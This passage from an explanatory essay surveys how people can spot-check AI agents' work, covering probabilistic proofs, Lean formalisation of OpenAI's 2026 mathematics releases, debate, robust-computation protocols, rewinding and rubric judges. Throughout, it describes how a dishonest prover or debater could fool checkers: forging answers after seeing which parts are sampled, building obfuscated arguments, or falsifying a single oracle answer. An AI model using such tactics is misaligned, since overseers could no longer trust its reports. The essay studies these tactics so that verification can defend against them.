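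### Whether an agent's deliverable qualifies

The verifier needs a formal statement of what makes the work correct. Programmers can write such statements for some software, such as that a sorting function returns the same items in sorted order, or that a trading program never holds more than a set amount of one share. They can't formalize "the program trades sensibly" or "the report gives a fair account of the evidence". A formal claim must also have a proof of manageable length. An agent can prove that a delivery route is under 500 kilometres by listing the stops, but there may be no short proof that no better route exists.

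The prover also has to re-encode the work, but re-encoding a report doesn't make its false claims easier to find, because the facts that would expose them are outside the text. Suppose an agent writes a report with 400 factual claims and encodes which of them are true, as in the Hadamard example. A typical position in the encoding then records whether an odd number of some 200 claims are true. If one claim is false, half of these entries are wrong, but to find out that an entry is wrong, a person would have to check all 200 claims against their sources. An ordinary error-correcting code doesn't help either, because it protects the file from damage in storage and would preserve an invented source along with everything else.

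A person judging a paragraph may make mistakes that a computer comparing three bits would not. As with ordinary spot checks, extra checks can make up for occasional lapses but not for systematic blind spots. Blind spots do more damage here because soundness has to hold against the worst possible proof, which may have all its faults where the checker never notices them. False alarms matter too. A checker who wrongly objects to one sound part in 20 would reject 40% of perfect proofs after ten checks. Researchers have also studied proofs that rely on human judgement, but these need further assumptions.

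Finally, the text has to be fixed before the checker chooses where to look. A prover that sees the verifier's three positions before answering can make up any two bits, give their sum as the third, and pass the linearity test every time. Anyone who commissions work from an agent can prevent this by storing a copy of the deliverable before drawing the random numbers. The protection fails if the agent can predict the draw. It also fails if the checker asks the agent to explain the sampled parts and counts the explanation as evidence, since the agent writes it after learning which parts were sampled.

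*Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) proposes regenerating random segments of a text to confirm which model produced it. A text that passes this check can still be wrong.

### Global properties without an encoding

Without re-encoding, how much a few local checks can reveal about a deliverable depends on the property being checked. Suppose a calculation multiplies 400 nonzero numbers. The product is positive if an even number of them are negative, and negative otherwise. A checker who has seen the signs of 399 factors still can't tell the sign of the product.

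Property testing, a branch of computer science that grew up alongside PCPs, therefore addresses an easier problem. A property tester must usually accept objects that have a property and usually reject objects that are far from having it, where "far" means that at least a fraction ε of the object would have to change to give it the property. It may accept or reject anything in between. The linearity test is one example. Testing whether a long string of bits has even parity is trivial under this definition, because changing one bit makes any odd string even, so no long string is far from even. Similarly, a program with one wrong sign is very close to a correct program, so a property tester is allowed to accept it even if the error makes the program useless.

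Some properties don't meet even this generous definition. Suppose a university has to fit its exams into three time slots, and two exams conflict if some student takes both. This is the problem of 3-colouring a graph, where the exams are points, the conflicts are lines between them, and the slots are colours. In some very large graphs, every small group of exams fits into three slots without a clash, yet any timetable for the whole university puts at least 30% of the conflicting pairs into the same slot.

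Sparse random graphs have both features. An exam with at most two conflicts can always be scheduled last, because at least one of the three slots will be free for it. A group of exams that doesn't fit must therefore contain a core in which every exam conflicts with at least three others in the core. If conflicts are scattered at random, with a fixed average number per exam, small groups almost never contain such a core. Over the whole university, however, any given timetable puts at least about a third of random pairs into the same slot. If the average number of conflicts is high enough, no possible timetable puts much less than a third of the conflicting pairs into the same slot.

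"Small" here means below some fixed, possibly tiny, share of the whole. In 2002 Andrej Bogdanov, Kenji Obata and Luca Trevisan proved that when the number of conflicts per exam is limited, every tester for this property must examine at least a fixed share of the graph, however large it is. If a typical exam conflicts with a fixed share of the others, a random sample of constant size is enough. Whether sampling works therefore depends on how densely the parts constrain each other.

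Requiring the agent to hand over extra material can also make spot checks much more effective. If the agent only claims that a timetable exists, local checks on the list of conflicts may reveal nothing, but if it has to supply the timetable, a checker who looks up ten random conflicting pairs has a 97% chance of finding at least one in the same slot. This sample would still miss a single clash, but sampling is unnecessary here because a computer can quickly check every pair.

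### Checking every step with Lean

Formal proofs allow the same shortcut. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check step by step. Lean rejects a 10,000-line proof if even one line is false. Mathematicians can leave gaps by writing the keyword "sorry", but these are easy to find with a search. OpenAI announced solutions to ten old problems in August 2026, and Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no such gaps.

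The checking itself takes little effort, but someone has to translate the proof into Lean, which is called formalisation. This used to take experts a very long time, but AI models now do much of it. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model worked for about 88 hours on the solution and 17 more on formalising and verifying it, or about a fifth as long.

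Only part of the mathematics OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 had been formalised. The company gave an internal model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro and says further Lean proofs will be released as they become available. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that some of the others might contain errors.

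OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing 722. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint reports that OpenAI revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error that led to the withdrawals.

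A random sample of 59 of the 722 manuscripts would have had a 23% chance of including at least one of the three, and the reader would still have had to notice the sign. There may also be faults that nobody has found yet. Infobae quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

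### What a Lean proof leaves open

Lean establishes that a formal theorem follows from the axioms, but readers of the accompanying paper usually want to know more, such as whether the written argument is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how a Lean proof can fail to settle this. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a false proof that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might conclude that the original argument was sound.

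Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. One estimate in the paper bounds the derivatives of a function using four additional derivatives of another, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. They claim only that the Lean proof doesn't verify the paper, not that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation from ordinary language is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, so it reveals little about how often a typical paper is mistranslated.

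A mismatch between two proofs is harmless to someone who needs only the theorem, but a formal theorem that isn't the one people wanted is a more serious problem. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical framework of particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense, and described this as part of another famous prize problem. A committee of five physicists withheld the 1,147-page manuscript and later released it. According to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a post by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit, the committee's assessments of the pure Yang–Mills part mostly check that the Lean version agrees with the ordinary-language claims.

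In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit objects to how OpenAI described the theorem. The official statement of the prize problem excludes "weak existence", which means showing that a sequence of approximations has some limit without establishing the limit's important properties. In his view, OpenAI's theorem proves only weak existence, so it doesn't solve the existence half of the prize problem. Lean can't detect this mismatch because it has no access to the prize rules. A person has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the official problem.

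## Spot checks when correctness rests on human judgement

The proof assistant Lean can check a proof without human help because every step has to follow a written rule. No written rule settles whether a contract clause protects the client or whether a report treats the evidence fairly, so checking these requires a person's judgement. Computer scientists model that person as an oracle, a source of answers that a procedure can query but not inspect. A database, the web or a laboratory test can also be an oracle. Each query may take an expert's time, so a useful check must use few queries.

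### Why the classical results fail

In an interactive proof, the verifier can question the prover instead of only reading a finished text, and the prover may have far more computing power than the verifier. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a fast verifier can check some computations that take exponential time. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) notes that Shamir's theorem and the PCP theorem are false when the computation may consult an arbitrary black box.

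The classical proofs turn each step of a computation into an equation, and the verifier tests random combinations of these equations, as in the Hadamard example. Writing an equation requires knowing the rule behind the step. The question "Is clause 17 fair?" has an answer, but there is no formula for finding it, so the verifier can't combine it with 999 similar questions and test them all at once.

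A proof system relativizes if its guarantees hold for every oracle. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute wrote in 2025 that "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) starts from this claim.

### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a scheme that adds a second prover. Two AI models defend opposite answers, and a person decides who wins. The three researchers proved that debate can settle the same large class of problems as the interactive proofs in Shamir's theorem, and their proof relativizes.

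The 2018 result allowed the honest debater unlimited computing power, which no real model has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed this assumption. If a task takes T steps, their honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps to win, and the number of human judgements stays constant as T grows. Their motivating example is a long contract. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, so every passage has to be right, but having an expert read the whole contract to produce a single training label would be far too expensive.

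In the simplest form of such a debate, one model writes out all the steps behind its claim, for example 1,000 judgements, one per clause, that the clause is sound. The other model disputes one step, and a person judges only that step. If the claim is false, at least one step is wrong, and an honest opponent will name it. If the claim is true, every step is right, so the person will accept whichever step a dishonest opponent names. If only one of the 1,000 clauses is bad, a checker who reads one at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it, while an honest opponent who knows where it is will point the person to it.

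The method fails if both models are dishonest, because the opponent can deliberately dispute a sound clause. Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two equally capable models with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues partly answer the objection about equal capability, since their honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. But they assume that the debaters can accurately predict human judgements, and that the honest one can write out reasoning that a careful person could check. A dishonest debater may also build an obfuscated argument, whose flaw is very hard to find. If the two debaters are copies of one model, they probably share blind spots, so an error that one makes may go unnoticed by the other.

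Experiments suggest that an opposing model helps judges. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reviews these experiments and reports that judges were more accurate when two models debated than when the judges questioned a single model that was assigned the wrong answer half the time.

### The limit for a single prover

A buyer who can't count on an honest opponent has to check the work of one untrusted model. In 2025 Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved that no method can do this efficiently for every computation that uses an oracle. Letting the buyer question the model doesn't help, and neither does limiting the model's computing power.

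Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, explain that a dishonest prover can carry out the whole procedure correctly except for changing one of the oracle's answers. Every later step is then consistent with the changed answer, so the verifier can discover the lie only by asking the oracle the same question. If the outcome depends on every answer, the verifier has to check them all.

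The hard case in the proof is the claim that a table of random bits, with m columns and 2^m rows, contains a row of all zeros. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) compares the rows to candidate drug molecules and the columns to laboratory tests, with a zero for each test passed. Anyone who knows a molecule that passes every test can name it, and a laboratory can confirm it by running the m tests. A verifier who skips a test cannot tell such a molecule from one that fails only that test.

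This is a worst-case result about random answers. Human judgements have patterns, and a verifier who knew the pattern could use it. Chen and colleagues show that a single query is enough in the special case where the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree. Two different polynomials of low degree disagree at almost every point, so a lie about one answer can be detected almost anywhere, much as in the Hadamard code. But the verifier must query the polynomial at random points, most of which correspond to no real question. A database operator could compute the values at those points, but a lawyer reviewing a contract can't give an opinion on a point that matches no clause.

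### Robust computations

In their main result, Chen and colleagues restrict the task instead of the oracle. They consider a procedure that combines an oracle's answers to ℓ yes-or-no questions into a verdict. The procedure is ε-robust if changing at most a fraction ε of the answers never changes the verdict.

Suppose the true verdict is "no" and a dishonest prover wants the verifier to accept "yes". The prover needs a list of answers that leads to "yes". By the definition of robustness, the verdict would still be "no" if at most εℓ answers were wrong, so the list must contain more than εℓ wrong answers. The verifier can find one of them by checking a random sample.

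The spot-check formula then applies, with ε as the error rate. Chen and colleagues use 2/ε checks, which keeps the chance of missing every wrong answer below 1/e², or about 14%. Lowering that chance to 5% takes about 3/ε checks, as in the rule of three. If ε is 10%, that is about 30 checks, however many answers the procedure uses.

Checking the answers is not enough, however, because the prover might have replaced a difficult question with an easy one and answered that correctly, or combined the answers wrongly. The protocol rules this out in three steps:

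1. The prover runs the whole procedure, records every question and answer, and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. It can later reveal any entry and prove that the entry was on the list, but it can't alter one without breaking the cryptography.
2. The prover gives a short proof that it knows a list with this fingerprint, and that the procedure, when fed these answers, produces these questions and the claimed verdict. This step involves no oracle, so a classical method, published by Joe Kilian in 1992, is sufficient.
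3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle. If any answer differs, the verifier rejects.

The fingerprint has the same purpose as storing a copy of a report before drawing the random numbers.

In real reviews, later questions often depend on earlier answers. A lawyer who decides that French law governs a contract will ask different questions than one who decides that English law does. Chen and colleagues sort such questions into d levels, where each level depends only on the ones before it. With the fingerprint, about 1/ε checks still suffice because it covers all levels at once, but it protects only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is safe against any prover. It needs about d/ε checks, because the verifier has to go through the levels one at a time and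 confirm at each level that the questions follow from earlier answers. With five levels, 30 checks become roughly 150, ignoring smaller factors.

Dependence between levels also makes robustness harder to achieve. Under the definition, an answer is wrong only if it is wrong for the question asked. If the lawyer misidentifies the governing law and then answers 300 follow-up questions correctly under that law, the list contains one error. If that error is enough to change the verdict, the procedure isn't robust. Much of agents' work on long tasks has this structure, because an early choice of data set or software design determines most of the later work.

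### Rewinding the model

A verifier who runs the AI model on its own computers doesn't need the fingerprint. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), the verifier saves a snapshot of the model once it has finished its work, asks it about one entry, restores the snapshot, and asks about the next. The model can't adapt an answer to fit the other questions, because it has no record of them after each restoration. Its possible answers are as fixed as a written list, without anyone having to write them out.

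The number of oracle queries is again about 1/ε. The prover's work grows only in proportion to the size of the computation, and the guarantee holds even against provers with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues see this last property as an advantage now that AI systems are attacking the foundations of cryptography. They cite a preprint, still under review, that claims a much faster way to break one widely used type of encryption.

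The protocol was tested on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small classifier that guesses a digit from six visible pixels and is right 59.4% of the time. For each image, the computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels and returned the majority answer on whether the image showed a given digit. The number of pixel sets ranged from 2^8 (256) to 2^26 (about 67 million).

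The verifier needed a median of about 76 queries at every size, with a false acceptance probability below one in a trillion. So few were enough because the majorities were large. In the median computation, about 31% of the answers could be wrong without changing the result, so the chance that 77 random queries would all miss enough errors to change it is at most about 0.69^77, or 4 × 10^−13. The verifier was slower than direct evaluation until the computation reached about seven million queries, but at the largest size it took an eighth as long. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation. These times understate the protocol's usefulness because the classifier's answers came from a precomputed table. The saving in queries would matter far more with an oracle that took real effort to consult.

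Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment establishes little. They chose 50 images whose majorities were already clear, and drew the pixels at random instead of letting an opponent select them. The verifier could also have estimated the majority by querying about as many random pixel sets without a prover or protocol. A prover becomes useful when the computation processes the answers further or chooses later questions based on earlier answers, and the experiment included neither.

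The guarantee also requires that the model keep no memory outside the snapshot. If it can write to a file that the verifier doesn't restore, it can record the earlier questions there. This requirement is hard to meet for an agent that uses the internet, shares a code repository or exchanges messages with other agents. The verifier would have to run the questioning in a sealed environment and restore all of it each time. Guan and colleagues don't count the work of saving and restoring, although copying the state of a large model takes time.

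Where the condition holds, rewinding also makes invented explanations riskier for the agent. The agent can still make one up for a sampled part, but it can't fit that explanation to those it gave for other parts, so a checker who asks separately about two related calculations may catch a contradiction.

### Proofs that need no questioning

Goldwasser and Kalai removed the exchange of messages in November 2026. In their system, the prover attaches a short proof to its work and updates it after every step, without storing or repeating earlier steps. The verifier makes on the order of λ/ε oracle queries, where the security parameter λ sets how small the risk of a false acceptance must be. A robust final verdict doesn't guarantee robust intermediate results, so a buyer who wanted to certify each milestone would need a margin at every one.

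The verifier must hold a secret key that hides which answers it will check. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that some such secrecy is unavoidable if the verifier follows a fixed public rule, makes few queries and shares only short public settings with the prover. In a majority vote, for example, a prover who can work out which few votes the verifier will look at needs only those votes to be "yes" to claim a majority falsely, even if all the others are "no".

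Their other solution doesn't require robustness. The oracle digitally signs each answer so that nobody can forge one, and the verifier doesn't have to query the oracle. Chiesa and colleagues independently reached a similar result, and note that everyone must trust the signer to sign only genuine answers. Signing suits a database, whose operator can sign millions of answers automatically, but it saves little human effort when the oracle is a person, because someone has to make and sign every judgement the verdict depends on.

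### How much margin real work has

Suppose a verdict is decided by the majority of 1,000 judgements, and the true split is 600 "no" to 400 "yes". A prover who wants the verifier to accept "yes" must falsify at least 101 judgements. But if the question is whether a contract is sound, and one bad clause among its 1,000 makes it worthless, falsifying a single judgement can be enough to change the verdict.

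| What the verdict depends on | Wrong answers needed to reverse it | Chance that 30 random checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, true split 600 to 400 | 101 | 96% | 28 |
| Majority, true split 550 to 450 | 51 | 80% | 56 |
| Majority, true split 510 to 490 | 11 | 29% | 238 |
| Majority, true split 501 to 499 | 2 | 6% | 777 |
| All 1,000 clauses, one of them bad | 1 | 3% | 950 |

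The verifier doesn't know the true split in advance, so it can't read the required number of checks off this table. With a simple vote, it can instead accept "yes" only if the prover reports at least 600 "yes" answers. If the true number is 500 or fewer, at least 100 of the reported answers must be false, and 30 checks will find one about 96% of the time. However, this rule also makes the verifier reject correct verdicts with narrow majorities.

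Robustness can vary between cases of the same task. A prover who calls a flawed contract sound must lie about every bad clause, so the protocols, like ordinary sampling, are good at catching contracts with many bad clauses but often miss those with only a few.

Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption because people make mistakes, and an outcome that changes with a few of their answers is "not very meaningful". That is reasonable for a survey, or for an estimate of how many customer complaints a company handled well. It is hard to defend for the contract, which is also their opening example, because a court can void an agreement over one clause and that outcome matters to the parties.

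They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority, but they leave open how to formalise this. Simply taking the majority judgement on each clause doesn't work for the contract. If five people judge each clause, there are 5,000 answers, and a prover can hide the bad clause by falsifying three of them. That is 0.06% of the answers, compared with 0.1% when one person judges each clause. Adding more people lowers the share further, towards 0.05%.

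Having several people judge each clause reduces honest mistakes. If each person misjudges a clause 10% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of five is wrong only 0.9% of the time. But a spot check has a margin only if one bad clause changes a large share of all the answers, which requires each question to cover much of the contract. A hundred lawyers who each read the whole contract would provide such a margin, but they would cost a hundred times as much as the single full reading that the spot check was supposed to avoid.

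More basically, these theorems require the verifier to have a full description of the procedure, including every question and how the answers combine, even if it lacks the time to carry it out. Nobody has such a description for judging an agent's deliverable such as a research project. Chen and colleagues list this among their open problems, along with finding out which realistic tasks are robust at all.

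### A reviewer who makes mistakes

In the work on debate and robust computations, human judgement defines the right answer. Zhang and colleagues instead treat the person as a verifier who can get a check wrong. In their example, an organiser tests a language model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts by checking randomly chosen requirements against the records. One such requirement is that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap.

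Each check has two error bounds. The number q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. The number c is the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

This is the earlier formula 1 − sp for a checker who overlooks faults, with the sensitivity s replaced by c and the error rate p by 1 − q. The organiser starts with an evidence score of 1, multiplies it by 1/q̄ after each passed check, and rejects the claim if any check fails. If the organiser accepts only when the score reaches 1/δ, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, however the model adapts its answers. This is because a false claim's score can't grow on average, so it reaches 20, for example, at most one time in 20.

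The organiser may also follow up on suspicions, as long as some checks remain random. If half of the checks are random and the other half contribute nothing in the worst case, the organiser needs about twice as many passes.

If the model always responds adequately, a true claim passes n checks with probability at least c^n, so each additional check gives the person another chance to reject good work by mistake. Suppose the organiser wants to distinguish a schedule without conflicts from one that fails at least 5% of the requirements, and accepts a 5% risk of approving a bad one.

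| Chance that the person carries out a check correctly | Passed checks required | Guaranteed chance of accepting a perfect schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66 | 0.1% |
| 99% | 60 | 55% |
| 99.9% | 59 | 94% |

These worst-case guarantees assume that any slip might make a sound requirement look like a conflict. In practice, an organiser would recheck an apparent conflict before rejecting the whole schedule. Even so, a review of many weak checks needs a very reliable person, and the organiser's attention will fade over 60 checks.

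Stronger checks make the problem much easier. To check the product of two large tables of numbers, a person can use Rūsiņš Freivalds's test, which multiplies both sides by a random string of zeros and ones and compares the results. The test exposes a wrong product at least half the time. A person who is 99% reliable then needs only five tests, and accepts a correct product at least 95% of the time. Zhang and colleagues compare five such tests with multiplying the tables directly, for the same total effort. Under their assumptions about how mental load affects accuracy, only the five tests meet both error targets.

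For the schedule, q follows from drawing at random from a complete list of requirements. A reviewer judging whether a report is fair has no such list, so they can't get q this way. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure c, because their simulations, on two sets of difficult exam questions, used a second language model as the reviewer. Answers that this model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others.

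## Splitting a deliverable into parts that can be judged separately

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer can pick any part of a deliverable and check it separately. This works only if each part has its own standard of correctness and someone has written down how it depends on the other parts.

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 when it flew too close to Mars, because a program on the ground gave the effect of thruster firings in pound-force seconds and the navigation software was written for newton-seconds. Both programs did their arithmetic correctly, and a reviewer who saw either one alone, with no note about units, would have had no reason to object. But NASA's interface specification required newton-seconds, so a reviewer who compared the ground program with it could have found the fault without opening the navigation software.

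Many parts of an agent's work can't be checked against a source document. A reviewer can compare a quotation with its source, but judging the choice of a data set requires knowing what question the project is trying to answer. Whether "costs fell by 12%" is true may depend on how the report defined "costs" 40 pages earlier.

### Judging one step at a time

Researchers tried this kind of checking with people before they relied on models for it. In the late 2010s, the nonprofit Ought studied factored cognition, the hypothesis that a group can solve hard problems by splitting them into small tasks for people who each know little about the rest of the problem. Factored evaluation applies the same idea to checking.

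In an experiment Ought reported in January 2020, participants judged steps from short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and decided whether it was valid. This exposed some false claims, because their arguments contained a step that looked implausible on its own. But participants disagreed so much about individual steps that Ought called the method brittle, even though the arguments had only one to five steps.

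OpenAI tried factored evaluation on a larger scale in 2021. A model based on GPT-3 summarised short passages of a book, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. The people who supervised its training judged one small summary at a time and didn't have to read the book. Other people, who had read it, then rated the final summaries out of seven. About 5% of the ratings were a six, roughly the average for summaries written by people, and 15% were a five. OpenAI also found that the summaries often read like lists of events, a weakness the supervisors could hardly have noticed from a single passage.

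### The cost of context

Context makes a part easier to judge, but reading it takes time. Suppose a 300-page report is split into 100 parts of three pages each, and judging each part requires reading ten other pages, such as the definitions and earlier results it relies on. Checking all 100 parts then takes 1,300 pages of reading, more than four times as much as reading the whole report once. Checking a sample of 20 parts takes 260 pages, only 13% less than reading the whole report, and gives much less assurance. If the report has a single fatal error, the sample has a 20% chance of including it, and if five parts are wrong, the sample has a 68% chance of including at least one of them.

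| Context needed per part | Reading for a sample of 20 parts | Reading for all 100 parts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 pages | 300 pages |
| 1 page | 80 pages | 400 pages |
| 3 pages | 120 pages | 600 pages |
| 10 pages | 260 pages | 1,300 pages |
| 12 pages | 300 pages | 1,500 pages |

If each part has p pages and needs c pages of context, a sample takes less reading than the whole deliverable only when it covers less than p/(p + c) of the parts. Here that limit is 3/13, or about 23 parts.

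The reviewer has less to read when parts share context. If all 20 sampled parts rely on the same ten pages, the reviewer reads those pages once, and the total falls to 70 pages. The agent could also condense each ten-page context into one page, but then someone has to check that the summary is accurate. Interfaces in programming, which state what a function accepts and returns, are better than such summaries because a compiler can check much of their accuracy automatically.

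The calculation also matters less when the reader is a language model, which can read 1,300 pages for a small fee. Most current methods of factored evaluation therefore use a model as the reader.

### Rubric trees

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025) uses rubrics, or lists of grading criteria, to grade agents that try to replicate machine-learning papers. Each rubric is a tree. The top node is the statement that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions, the nodes below it might each cover one contribution, and the bottom nodes, called leaves, are small, precise requirements. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves, or about 416 per paper. Each node is weighted by its importance relative to its siblings. If one contribution has three-quarters of the total weight and a leaf has a tenth of the weight within that contribution, the leaf counts for 7.5% of the score.

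A judge needs to grade only the leaves of the rubric, because a parent counts as met when all its children are met. This is valid only if the children cover everything that matters about the parent, so the result depends on who wrote the rubric. OpenAI wrote each rubric with one of the original paper's authors, which took several weeks per paper.

That effort is more worthwhile the more often a developer reuses the rubric. If writing it takes 120 hours and the developer grades 10,000 training attempts with it, the writing time comes to about 43 seconds per attempt. For a client who wants to check one report, writing the rubric may take longer than reading the report. PaperBench also derives its requirements from finished papers, and an agent on a new research project has no finished paper to derive them from.

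*AutoSOTA* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes the tree. The model gives the root a fixed total weight, splits each task into pass/fail sub-tasks, and divides the task's weight among them. It stops splitting when a node's weight falls below a threshold or the tree reaches its maximum depth. When a replication fails, developers can follow the tree down to the step that went wrong. However, if the model omits a requirement near the top, no leaf below will test for it.

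According to *Prosa* (2026), judging one criterion at a time is easier than giving an overall score because the judge doesn't have to weigh many qualities against each other. Even so, the best automated judge that OpenAI tested for PaperBench, based on its o3-mini model, reached an F1 score of only 0.83 against human grades. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that were correct with the share of true passes it found, and a perfect judge scores 1.

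Some criteria also don't have yes-or-no answers. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which has over 2,500 expert-written criteria for research reports, lets graders mark a criterion as partially satisfied. In its stricter pass/fail version, a partially satisfied criterion counts as a failure.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tests judges on 2,458 individual criteria, 1,615 for research answers and 843 for coding work. It measures balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied criteria and its accuracy on unsatisfied ones. Ordinary accuracy can mislead because, if agents satisfy 90% of the criteria, a judge that always answers "satisfied" is right 90% of the time. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

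These rubrics divide the standard of correctness into separate criteria, but the judge still reads the whole output for each one. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), for example, the judge model receives the full report every time it scores a criterion. The coding records in the 2,458-item test average 49,400 tokens, so judging 200 criteria separately on one such record would mean processing nearly ten million tokens. Supplying the full text avoids the risk of giving the judge too little context, but it is practical only because the judge is a machine.

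### What 200 verdicts add up to

Suppose a judge grades 200 criteria, is right 95% of the time, and makes its mistakes independently. If π is the share of criteria the deliverable truly meets, the share m that the judge passes is on average

m = 0.95π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.05 + 0.9π

A deliverable that meets 70% of the criteria therefore scores about 68%, and one that meets 80% scores about 77%. The judge's mistakes typically shift each score by about 1.5 percentage points, so the scores rank the two deliverables reliably, which is often enough for training.

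A buyer who wants to know whether everything is right is much worse off. The chance that the judge correctly passes all 200 criteria of a perfect deliverable is

0.95^200 ≈ 0.000035

or about one in 28,500. To raise it to 95%, the judge could make only one mistake in about 3,900 verdicts.

The buyer can have an expert recheck only the criteria that the judge marked as unmet. On a perfect deliverable, the judge wrongly marks about ten criteria as unmet, and the expert corrects them. If one criterion is truly unmet, there is a 95% chance that it is among the 11 or so that the expert rechecks. This takes far less work than judging all 200, but the expert won't see the unmet criterion if it is of a kind that the judge always misses.

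Asking the judge several times helps less than getting independent verdicts would, because samples from one model share its blind spots. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) samples its judge three times per attempt to make the scores less variable. If three verdicts on each of the 200 criteria were independent and the majority decided, accuracy on each criterion would rise from 95% to 99.3%, and the chance of correctly passing a perfect deliverable would rise to 23%.

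The judge in that project scores only five broad qualities, including whether the experiment tests what the paper describes and whether the agent acted honestly. The judge is also an agent, with access to the code, the version history, the full record of the attempt and the same computing resources. Its criteria are vaguer than PaperBench's leaves, but it can trace a suspicious result across files, which a judge that sees only one part cannot do.

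### Checking claims one by one

Fact-checking software splits text automatically. In 2023 Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which breaks a biography into single-fact statements and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT's biographies scored 58%.

In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind had a language model split long answers into statements and check each one with Google searches. On about 16,000 statements, the model agreed with human raters 72% of the time. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with the model in 76 and with the raters in 19. If both were right whenever they agreed, the model was right about 93% of the time and the raters 77%. The true figures are probably lower, since both will sometimes have made the same mistake.

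Taking a sentence out of its paragraph can change its meaning. To check "sales rose by 12%", the software must add the company and the year, and if it adds the wrong year, it tests a claim the report never made. Claimify, a tool that Microsoft Research presented in 2025, skips sentences whose meaning it can't settle from context. Its developers report that 99% of the claims it extracts follow from the original sentence, though those claims may still be false.

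This method works best for claims that have a source. *DEEPRUBRIC* separates factual criteria from logical ones, such as whether a report makes a certain comparison or draws a certain conclusion, and gives the judge supporting evidence only for the factual ones. True claims can also mislead in combination, as when a biography mixes facts about two people with the same name.

### Facts for a solver

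A judge can get each fact right and still combine them wrongly. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) leaves the combining to a solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas hold. A language model turns the user's request into formulas and answers narrow questions about the record of the agent's actions. The solver then checks whether the answers satisfy the formulas.

In their example, a user asks for a trip to Paris with a budget of $800 and says that if the agent books a flight, the hotel stay must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight that lands on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March, for $750 in total. The solver accepts the price and rejects the dates.

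The example also shows a weakness that Zhou and colleagues don't mention. Their formula requires check-in on or after the day of arrival, but the user asked for the same day. A hotel booking that starts on 17 March would pass the check but break the user's rule. As with the Lean proofs, the solver can give the correct result for a formula that doesn't match what the user meant.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on records from seven agent models. The table averages their accuracy figures across these models, and Claude Opus 4.5 is the judge in every column.

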